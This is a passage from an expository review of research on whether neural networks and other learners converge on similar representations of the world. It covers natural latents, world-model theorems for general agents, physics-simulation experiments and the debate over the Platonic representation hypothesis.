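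Real models never agree exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues found that the result can fail completely when models agree only approximately. A simplified version of their construction uses pictures with four labels. In one model, **f** points north for cats, east for dogs, south for trucks and west for ships. The other model exchanges the directions for dogs and trucks. In both models, **f** has length 1, and each label's own list has length 20 and points the same way as **f** does for that label's pictures. For a picture of a cat, the first model gives "dog" a probability of about two in a billion and "truck" about four in a billion billion, while the second swaps these two probabilities. Both models give "cat" a probability of almost 1.

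No linear map connects these representations, because cats and trucks point in opposite directions in the first model, and a linear map would keep them opposite, but they are at right angles in the second. By making the labels' lists longer, we can bring the predictions as close together as we like without changing **f**. "Close" here means a small *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average loss from predicting with one distribution when the other is correct. Disagreements about events that almost never happen barely affect this average, but they can reflect entirely different representations.

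Nielsen and colleagues likewise found that some networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, did about equally well but had quite different representations. They also defined a stricter measure of the distance between models, based on how the logarithms of the probabilities vary, and proved that models close by this measure must have similar representations. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations.

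The construction works most easily when each picture has one correct label. Text usually has several plausible continuations, so a good language model has to get many more probabilities right. This may limit how much such models' representations can differ, but Nielsen and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee it.

### Natural latents

In Wentworth and Lorell's setup, Alice knows that she and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but she doesn't know how his model works. They ask which latent variables she can use and still be sure that hers are functions of his latent variables. They require Bob's latent variable to account for all the dependence between *X*₁ and *X*₂.

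Their answer is a *natural latent*, a variable that meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once we know the variable, *X*₁ tells us nothing more about *X*₂.
- *Redundancy*: we can work out the variable from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two batches of a thousand tosses. The coin's bias meets both conditions, because the batches are independent once we know the bias, and either batch reveals it almost with certainty.

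In the exact case, each batch determines the kind of coin, so both batches always give the same answer. By the mediation condition, the batches are independent given any value of Bob's latent variable. Two independent results can always match only if neither can vary, so each value of Bob's variable allows only one kind of coin. Anyone who knows Bob's variable can therefore work out Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of variable gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the complete record of the first batch as his latent variable, because once that record is known, the first batch provides no further information about the second. He could also use the record of the second batch. The guarantee therefore requires Alice's variable to be a function of each record, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents, each variable is a function of the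 other.

The theorem allows for small errors in the two conditions. In one example, all biases of the coin are equally likely, and the variable is whether a batch of a thousand tosses has a majority of heads. Two batches usually have the same majority, but may not if the coin is nearly fair. On average, someone who has seen one batch is still missing 0.058 bits of information about the majority in the other. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's exact bias is missing at most 0.12 bits.

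Natural latents determine what information two agents share, but not how they divide it into variables. If we take two identical photographs of each disc, Alice's variables, size and brightness, together form a natural latent, and so do Bob's rotated variables. But if the lighting varies independently between the photographs, they share only the disc's size, so size alone is a natural latent. Whether the theorem picks out a familiar concept therefore depends on which parts of the world we compare.

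The redundancy condition also means that we could always work out a natural latent from observations. The velocity of Newton's universe through absolute space can't be a natural latent, because no observation could reveal it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover permanent ties, where rival theories fit all possible evidence equally well. In comments on Wentworth and Lorell's paper, a reader noted that this limit matters for AI too, because people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't reveal.

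### How often natural latents exist

Exact natural latents are rare. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects the two conditions with older measures of common information. The first is how much we can work out with certainty from either variable alone, and the second is how much we need to know to explain the whole connection between them. An exact natural latent that captures the connection exists only if the two amounts are equal, and they usually aren't. For example, if *X*₁ is a random bit and *X*₂ is a copy that is wrong 1% of the time, each carries about 0.92 bits of information about the other. But we can't work out anything about *X*₁ with certainty from *X*₂ alone, so the first amount is zero. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) concludes that the theory has to rely on approximation, even for two cameras filming the same room from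 opposite corners.

A reader of an earlier post on natural latents raised a related worry about social science, that the redundancy condition seems to allow only generalizations without exceptions. Women may be nicer than men on average, but nobody could learn this by meeting one woman and one man. The condition requires only that the average difference be recoverable, not each person's niceness. That difference could be learned from either of two large groups of women and men, just as a coin's bias can be learned from a thousand tosses but not from one.

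Agents whose predictions differ slightly are harder to deal with. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell imagine a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. Their predictions then diverge by only about 50 bits, but her natural latent contains a million bits and his contains none.

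This refutes the general claim that a small divergence implies similar natural latents. It is less worrying as a model of real learners, because Alice and Bob expect completely different outputs, and 50 bits is small only compared with a million. Some readers thought the result was right as it stood, because a single decisive experiment can change how scientists divide up the brain.

The theory has also had a more serious setback. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), by Wentworth and Lorell, presents a theorem meant to cover variables that each part of the world reveals only probabilistically. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a counterexample, which led them to a mistake in the proof. Wentworth and Lorell replied that they were more than 80% sure the mistake was fatal to a large part of their theory. Lorell proved a replacement with a different measure of error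 in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025). The guarantee for Alice and Bob still holds because it uses the stricter redundancy condition.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* deals with another limitation of natural latents, that each is a single undivided variable. *A summary of condensation* gives the example of points that form four clusters, which in turn form two groups. Each group's center affects two clusters, and each cluster's center affects only its own points. Suppose that in two models we can work out every latent variable from any single observation it affects, and the variables meet certain independence conditions. Then each variable in one model is a function of the corresponding variable in the other and the broader variables above it. Real clusters overlap, so this normally holds only approximately. Natural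 latents are the special case with one shared variable.

### What a capable agent must know

The theorems so far assume that both learners already make the same predictions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents that can achieve many different goals must at least contain similar predictions. Each agent acts in a world with finitely many states and can see which state the world is in. The world's law is the set of probabilities P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.

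They extract these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 35% of the time. We tell the agent to press one of two buttons and then pull the lever 20 times. With the first button, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times, and with the second, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. The second button is the best choice when *k* is 6 or less, and the first is best when *k* is 7 or more. An agent that always makes the best choice switches buttons at 7, and dividing 7 by the 20 pulls gives 0.35.

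Let *n* be the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and let its chance of success always be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. The error in an extracted probability *P* is then at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

With goals of 201 steps, *δ* = 0.1 and *P* = 0.5, the error bound is about 0.05. An agent that optimizes only for the result of its next action need not contain such a model, and even one that plans far ahead may be badly wrong about rare events. Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

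Two very capable agents in the same world must therefore contain nearly the same probabilities for the outcomes of each action. These probabilities determine the agents' predictions but not their hidden variables, since the agents in the theorem can see the whole state of the world. They don't determine causes either, because when two features of the world always change together, the probabilities usually fit either one causing the other equally well. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes an earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt that does determine causes, but it requires an agent that still performs well after many different interventions on its world.

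The extracted model also uses the tester's vocabulary, because the tester states the goals. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, asks how much of an agent's beliefs we can recover from its behavior. Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities, but they say they aren't trying to recover the agent's own picture of the world.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state. The goals in this version refer to the true hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell, and someone else has to know the hidden states to score it. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that such agents must know the hidden variables. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying world. For example,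 in a world that looks the same in every state, an agent could achieve such goals perfectly while knowing nothing about the states.

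## Controlled experiments: networks trained on the same physical data

It is hard to know whether a real network meets the conditions of a theorem about learners, so researchers have trained networks on simple systems whose laws they know and checked what the networks learned. Networks that predict equally well often differ in other ways. The model a network learns also depends heavily on its design and on how researchers present the data.

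### Equal scores and different behavior

An epidemic is a simple case in which the data fit many models equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use a standard model in which each infected person passes on the disease at a rate *β* and stays infectious for *D* days on average. While nearly everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows in proportion to

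e^((*β* − 1/*D*)*t*),

so early data reveal *β* − 1/*D* but not *β* or *D* separately. For example, if *β* is 0.6 per day and *D* is 2 days, the growth rate is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If *β* is 0.15 and *D* is 20, it is 0.15 − 0.05, which is also 0.1. The two epidemics look the same at first, but at the peak about 1.5% of the population is infected in one and about 30% in the other.

When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early data by gradient descent, the result depended on their initial guess for *D*. Some of the fitted models predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. Later data would distinguish between them, and epidemiologists can often do so sooner by finding out how long patients stay infectious.

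The same team then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for recognizing objects in photographs. The copies differed only in the random numbers used in training. All scored about 76% on new pictures from the same collection, but their scores varied more on altered pictures.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
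| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

On the pixelated pictures, a fairly good network scored about 22% and a fairly bad one about 17%, and their scores on ordinary pictures barely predicted which would do better. The altered pictures were therefore not just harder, since that would have lowered every network's score by about the same amount.

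The team also trained BERT, an early language model, five times, and then trained 20 copies of each version to judge how similar two sentences are. The models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But some relied much more than others on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

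The ResNet-50 networks had equal scores, but even on the ordinary pictures, two of them gave different answers 16% of the time on average. The study shows that a test score is a poor guide to how a model will behave elsewhere. Researchers have to examine what networks store to find out whether those that predict alike can still model the world differently.

### Whether a network rediscovered Copernicus

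Iten, Metger and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, built a network called SciNet that must compress its observations into a few numbers and answer questions from those numbers alone. In one experiment, they gave it the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, simulated with circular orbits, and had it predict these directions week by week. SciNet could store only two numbers, and to move forward a week it could only add a fixed amount to each.

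The direction of Mars from the Earth doesn't work as one of these numbers, because Mars sometimes moves backward against the stars. But as seen from the Sun, the Earth moves steadily by about 6.9° a week and Mars by about 3.7°. SciNet learned to store combinations of these two angles, and its predictions were accurate to within 0.4% of a full circle. Iten and colleagues describe this as switching to a Sun-centered representation and compare it to Copernicus's conclusion.

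The network found a hidden regularity, since its data included no angles measured from the Sun. But the result doesn't favor Copernicus's system over Tycho's, because both have the same relative positions. A number that describes the Earth's motion around the Sun in Copernicus's system also describes the Sun's motion around the Earth in Tycho's, and the direction of Mars from the Sun is the same in both.

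With circular orbits, the two angles also fit Ptolemy's system, in which Mars moves around a small circle whose center moves around the Earth on a large one. The large circle turns 3.7° a week, and the small one turns 6.9°, the same rate as the Sun. SciNet only had to predict directions, and all three systems give the same ones.

The data also did not determine how to divide the information between the two stored numbers. The sum of the angles grows by about 10.6° a week and their difference by about 3.2°, so storing the sum and difference would have worked just as well as storing the angles. SciNet stored mixtures of this kind, much like Bob's mixtures of size and brightness. The rule about adding a fixed amount excluded the angles seen from the Earth, and Iten and colleagues chose that rule. They say that people have to choose what makes a representation good, and that it is not a property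 of the physical system.

### The right number of variables

A color video frame of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, but two numbers, the angle and how fast it is changing, are enough to describe a swinging pendulum. To test whether a network could discover this from video alone, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, trained one to predict the next frames and then measured how many independent variables its internal numbers encoded.

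They did this by counting neighbors. If points lie along a line, doubling the search distance around one of them doubles the number of neighbors. On a flat surface, it multiplies the number by four, and in a four-dimensional space by sixteen. The internal numbers for a double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from another, behaved like points in a four-dimensional space. Four is correct, because two angles and two speeds describe the pendulum's state. Chen and colleagues then trained a second network to compress the information into four variables.

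Those variables need not be the familiar ones. Chen and colleagues point out that one could also describe a pendulum by its kinetic and potential energy. Strictly, one would also have to say which side it is on and which way it is moving. Any reversible mixture of the angle and speed would also do, and the number of variables would stay the same. The experiment therefore gives good reason to expect accurate networks to agree on how many variables a system has, but little reason to expect agreement on which ones.

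Researchers can narrow the choice of variables by adding a preference. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) compares variables learned from video with and without a requirement that they change smoothly over time. The variables were highly disorganized without the requirement and followed smoother and more coherent paths with it. The smoother variables are easier for people to study, but researchers can't establish from a video that they are the true ones.

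### Two forms of mechanics

Physicists can write the laws of mechanics in several ways that give the same motions. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, tested which one networks would choose. Let *x* be the position of a weight on a spring and *y* its velocity. With convenient units, its kinetic energy is *T* = *y*²/2 and its potential energy is *V* = *x*²/2. In the *Hamiltonian* form, one starts from *T* + *V*, and the acceleration is minus its slope with respect to *x*, which is −*x*. In the *Lagrangian* form, one starts from *S* = *T* − *V* and uses

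acceleration = (*Sₓ* − *Sₓᵧ* *y*) / *Sᵧᵧ*,

where each subscript means taking the slope with respect to that variable. Here *Sₓ* is −*x*, *Sₓᵧ* is 0 and *Sᵧᵧ* is 1, so the acceleration is again −*x*.

Fu and colleagues' network learned a separate function *S* for each physical system. It then calculated 172 terms from *S* and its slopes, and learned how much weight to give each term when predicting acceleration, with the same weights required for every system. They trained many copies from different random starts, beginning with the spring and then adding a pendulum, a gravitational system, a spring obeying special relativity and two invented systems.

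They measured agreement in several ways, first by comparing 50 copies trained on the same system. For each copy, they recorded what every term contributed to 512 predictions and reduced these contributions to the single pattern that accounted for most of the variation. They found that these patterns were strongly correlated across copies and concluded that the copies had learned the same underlying theory. But they also report that for the simpler systems this pattern is mostly the true acceleration. Any two accurate networks would agree about that, so the correlation is weak evidence that the copies share anything more than their predictions.

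The second measure, which is more informative, classified each copy by fitting its function *S* with *c*₁*T* + *c*₂*V*. A copy counted as Hamiltonian if the coefficients had the same sign and Lagrangian if they had opposite signs. Over 90% of copies were Hamiltonian when trained on only the spring or the pendulum. As the later systems were added, most copies shifted toward the Lagrangian form.

They also tested whether the weighted terms could be converted into the two terms of the Lagrangian formula. On the double pendulum, the match had an *R*² of 0.97 for the Lagrangian form and 0.73 for the Hamiltonian, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The conversion usually failed when they tried it with two arbitrary terms instead, which suggests that the fit didn't succeed merely because it had so many adjustable numbers. On the relativistic spring, however,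 the two forms scored 0.9999 and 0.9995, so the test hardly distinguished them.

The design favored the Lagrangian form, because Hamilton's equations require momentum and the networks received velocity. With a mass of 1, the two are equal for the ordinary spring but not in special relativity. At 60% of the speed of light, the weight's true acceleration is about half of what Hamilton's formula gives if velocity replaces momentum. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of coordinates ruled out an accurate Hamiltonian solution and that the shift is therefore not very surprising. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the shift began with the gravitational system, where both forms still work.

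Most physicists regard the two forms as the same theory, so even a lasting split between the networks would not have been a disagreement about the world. It could still matter to someone trying to interpret a network's model. One copy trained only on the spring gave significant weight to 42 terms, although the single term −*x* would have been enough. Most of these terms were multiples of one another, so the apparently complicated theory was the simple one expressed with redundant terms.

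### The inductive bias probe

Someone who understands Newton's laws can use them for more than predicting orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used this idea to test what a transformer had learned from 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer received the planets' positions at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. For solar systems not in its training data, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999.

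To find out whether it had learned Newton's account of the orbits, they developed the *inductive bias probe*, which works as follows:

1. Choose a world model to test for. It specifies what state each input is in.
2. Invent many small datasets in which the correct output depends only on the state.
3. Train a separate copy of the network a little further on each dataset. This is called *fine-tuning*.
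4. Check whether the copies give matching outputs for new inputs that are in the same state, and whether they distinguish inputs in different states.

The simplest example is a walker on a line with five positions. Starting from position 1, the moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both lead to position 2. The probe labels each position 0 or 1 at random and fine-tunes the network on a hundred labeled sequences of moves. A network that keeps track of position should give these two sequences the same label, however the positions are labeled. The probe repeats this with 100 sets of labels and rescales the results so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect.

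A transformer and an LSTM trained on such walks both predicted a legal next move every time, and only the new tasks revealed a difference between them. The transformer scored only 0.48 for treating sequences that lead to the same position alike and 0.68 for distinguishing sequences that lead to different positions, while the LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

The state of each solar system consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with a simple model given this state directly. The transformer often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in similar states.

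They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the same procedure started from the true state, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

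This test was partly unfair. A planet much lighter than its star follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, but the force on it is proportional to its mass, so positions alone underdetermine the force. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two correct forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. In another test they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which cancels the masses, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and again did not recover Newton's law. The failure is therefore real, though the formulas make it look worse than it is.

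The researchers found a clue to what such networks learn by studying the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing pieces. After training on lists of moves, the networks proposed legal moves more than 99% of the time. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board usually allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. Their training had required them to know which moves were legal, and different boards can allow the same moves.

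A network can score low on the probe and still have learned something useful about the state. The Othello transformer scored no better on the probe than a transformer with no previous training. But when both were given much more data to learn which player had more pieces on the board, the Othello transformer reached 96% accuracy and the other reached 75%. The probe also tests only for world models that somebody has specified. A network that fails may be using a different model, or a collection of rules of thumb that work only for particular tasks.

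### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the transformer's failure to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word, so the network started training with no information that interval 3,000 was next to interval 3,001. It only partly learned how the intervals were arranged. The best method Liu and colleagues found for reading a coordinate from the network's numbers for these words had an *R*² of only 0.86. Without an accurate map of space, it is hard to calculate distances, and therefore any force that depends on them.

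They first gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby points started out with similar inputs. But each prediction became part of the input for the next, so small errors grew, and the predicted planet often crashed into the Sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With both changes, it predicted orbits more accurately than the version with intervals.

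They then varied the *context length*, the number of earlier positions the network can use, and tried to read two sets of quantities from its internal numbers. One set describes the shape and orientation of the orbit's ellipse, as in Kepler's laws, and the other describes the gravitational force.

| Context length | *R*² for the ellipse | *R*² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
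| 2 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. It makes sense that a short memory should favor forces. If **r** is the planet's present position and **r**₋ the one before, its next position is approximately

2**r** − **r**₋ + **a**(Δ*t*)²,

where **a** is the acceleration due to gravity and Δ*t* is the time between positions. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so a network that sees only two positions has to work out **a** to know how much the path bends. With a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse and follow the curve.

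The Keplerian network made more accurate predictions because an error in one of a hundred positions hardly changes the ellipse, while an error in one of two badly distorts the planet's apparent velocity. Choosing between the networks by accuracy would therefore have meant picking the one that represented forces less precisely. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network will cope better with situations unlike its training data. This is a reasonable guess because, if there were a second star, its pull could be added to that of the first, but the planet's path would no longer be an ellipse.

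The networks differed less than their names suggest. An *R*² of 0.9 means that each network also contained a fair approximation of the other's quantities. If the star's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity are enough to calculate its whole ellipse, so the networks had the same information and differed in which quantities were easy to read. Finding a quantity inside a network also doesn't prove that the network uses it, and researchers have to know in advance what to look for.

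The task was also easier than the earlier one because the star had the same mass in every simulation, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In the earlier experiment, the stars' masses varied tenfold. Liu and colleagues looked for forces inside the network, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could use what it had learned on a new task, so a network could pass the first test and fail the second.

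### Whether more tasks would bring networks together

In these experiments, each network learned from only one or a few kinds of system. Training on more kinds would probably leave a network with fewer ways to fit the data. Fu and colleagues followed one network as they added systems, and the number of terms it needed for the spring fell from 20 to 6. By the end, it used nearly the same few terms for all four systems. Other networks fitted the first systems well but failed on the next.

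More tasks help only if the competing models perform differently on them. Adding more orbits around a single star would not have made ellipses a worse basis for prediction than forces, but adding a task with two stars probably would have. No task about a pendulum's motion can show whether angle and speed are better variables than some reversible mixture of them, although a network may learn a new task faster with one set than with the other.

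When networks agree, the reason may be their design rather than the world. Fu and colleagues gave every copy the same 172 terms, the same kind of data and the same order of systems, and varied only the random start. When training began with harder systems instead, the copies came to rely on different terms. Fu and colleagues also tried other kinds of network, but these were much less stable in training. Liu and colleagues kept the orbits the same and varied how much of the past each network received as input, and this changed which physical quantities the network represented most accurately.

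## Comparisons of large trained models: how alike they are and why

Researchers can check a model trained on simulated orbits against the law that generated them. There is no known law behind all the text and pictures on the internet, so researchers compare large models with one another. Separately trained models are alike in some respects, but researchers dispute how alike they are and why.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

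The present debate began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one scene. If the hypothesis is right, a network that learns from enough photographs and another that learns from enough text will both infer the underlying scene and represent it in similar ways.

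Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training data and purpose. Models that did well on many visual tasks had similar representations, while the representations of weak models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

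They suggest three causes. Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks' preference for simple functions narrows the choice further. They also prove that convergence happens in an idealized world, where events are discrete and every picture or caption identifies exactly one event. Their learner has to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. With enough data, the similarity it gives to observations *a* and *b* becomes

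log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*)P(*b*))] + a constant.

If *a* and *b* each have a probability of 10% and occur together with a probability of 4%, they occur together 4 times as often as they would if they were independent, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 1.39. A learner that sees only pictures and one that sees only captions both arrive at 1.39, because pictures and captions have the same probabilities as the events behind them.

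Real pictures and captions do not meet this condition. Huh and colleagues admit that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and that it is hard to see how a picture could convey a belief in free speech. With more detailed captions, the language models' representations matched the vision models' more closely, which suggests that missing information limits the agreement.

### Measuring likeness

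Researchers compare two networks by which inputs each treats as alike, because there is no reason to expect the individual numbers inside them to match. *Neighbor overlap* is the share of an item's *k* nearest neighbors that two models have in common, averaged over all items. Suppose an image model and a language model each place five items along a line, and *k* is 2.

| Item | Place in image model | Two nearest | Place in language model | Two nearest | Shared |
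|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | dog, wolf | 4 | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Dog | 3 | wolf, cat | 5 | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | 4 | dog, cat | 0 | cat, dog | 2 |
| Car | 10 | truck, wolf | 11 | truck, dog | 1 |
| Truck | 12 | car, wolf | 13 | car, dog | 1 |

The models share 8 of 10 neighbors, so the overlap is 0.8. If we count only the nearest neighbor, it falls to 0.6, because the dog's nearest neighbor is the wolf in the image model and the cat in the language model. Two unrelated models of *n* items would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which is 0.5 for two neighbors and 0.25 for one. The models therefore agree on the broad division between animals and vehicles, but less on the details.

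*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) is a global measure. For each model, we make a table of the similarity between every pair of items and adjust it so that the average similarity is zero. We then calculate how closely the two tables match. The score is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other. When both models place items along a line, CKA is the squared correlation between the two sets of positions, which is 0.70 in the example. Unlike neighbor overlap, CKA depends on how far apart items are, and large differences count for more than small ones.

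Huh and colleagues mostly used neighbor overlap, with ten neighbors and 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. Chance would give a score of about 0.01. The best match between a language model and a vision model scored 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbors in ten on average. The researchers left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

### The dispute of 2026

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two reasons larger models can look more alike by chance. The first is width. With a limited number of test items, even unrelated representations get a CKA similarity score above zero, and this score rises with the number of independent directions in which the representations vary. It is about 0.2 with 1,024 items and 200 such directions in each model. The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every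 layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare (900 for two 30-layer networks), so a high score is more likely to turn up by chance.

To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, and repeated the procedure, including the search for the best layers. They counted only the part of the real score that exceeded nearly all the shuffled scores. For example, if the real score is 0.40 and 95% of the shuffled scores are below 0.25, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.20.

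Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which things are near each other, but not on an overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the neighbor overlap. Among only 1,024 items, two models may pick the same neighbor because the set contains nothing closer. With millions of items, a vision model may match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car in any pose. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap for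 ten neighbors between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times what would be expected by chance among 15 million items. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbors, so that the number of neighbors grew with the collection, the overlap between vision and language models was stable. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved the match only up to about 100 to 250 words. Even with 500-word captions, the match in how the models ranked all pairs by similarity was only 51–58% as good as the match between two vision models.

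They also tested whether the trend had continued in newer language models. It had partly continued when they measured ability by tests close to predicting text. Newer models did better than older ones on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but matched the vision model no more closely.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Neighbor overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper instead uses a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the shortest network of links that connects all the items in each model. In the example, the image model's links are cat–dog, dog–wolf, wolf–car and car–truck. The language model's are wolf–cat, cat–dog, dog–car and car–truck, so the models share two links out of four.

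By this measure, agreement grew with model size, much as neighbor overlap did, and was above chance for all 204 pairs. You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared neighbor or link if its length differed between the two models. Under a lenient rule, the neighbor scores kept 85.6% of their value and the link scores kept 83.0%. Under a strict rule, they kept 5.8% and 5.5%. Low scores are unsurprising under the strict rule, since a 1% difference in length removes nearly two thirds of the credit. It is more telling that the advantage of larger models shrank as the rule became stricter.

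### How much of the disagreement comes from the measurements

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strength. Two models that agree on every distance must also agree on every neighbor, but they can agree on every neighbor and still differ on distances. The version of the original hypothesis that Huh and colleagues proved for the idealized world implies agreement on all distances. Most of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from neighbor overlap, one of the weakest tests.

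Koepke and colleagues had made their test finer as well as larger, because an item's ten nearest neighbors among millions are much closer to it than its ten nearest among a thousand. Shi and colleagues also repeated the experiment with between 256 and 16,384 pictures. Each doubling of the number of pictures reduced the overlap between vision and language models by about a third and the overlap between two vision models by about 14%. It made almost no difference to the overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random starts. The drop is therefore partly an effect of scale, but it also reflects a real difference between the models, because a finer test does not lower the score of models that agree on details.

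The network of links is a less global measure than it seems, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. Such links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared, so most of the apparent global agreement was local agreement counted again.

In some families of language models, correcting for chance removed or reversed the tendency of larger models to score higher, because the score that chance alone could produce grew with model size at least as fast as the measured score did. The table shows the correlation between a language model's size and its CKA score with vision models, using the best-matching layers.

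| Family of language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families, though two of them had only three model sizes. They reasonably conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values before comparing representations. Without this small step, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer reversed for both CKA and neighbor overlap. A result that depends on choices about layers and data preparation is weak support for a claim about all capable systems.

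Shi and colleagues looked for a rule that would turn a vision model's distances into a language model's, or the reverse, while keeping their order. The rule they found explained almost nothing beyond what a straight-line conversion did, so the remaining differences between the models include which pairs are closer together, not just how much distances are stretched or compressed.

### What agreement would show

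Two models with a perfect score could still have different variables. Alice's and Bob's variables for the pictures of discs differ by a rotation, which leaves every distance unchanged, so they would score 1 on all these measures. A low score does not prove that models hold different information either. If Bob stretched one of his variables a hundredfold, he would have the same information as before, but many discs would get new neighbors.

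Two models can also group inputs the same way but contain different explanations of them. For example, a follower of Tycho and a follower of Copernicus would group nights the same way if they sorted them by the planets' positions relative to the Earth, but they would explain those positions differently.

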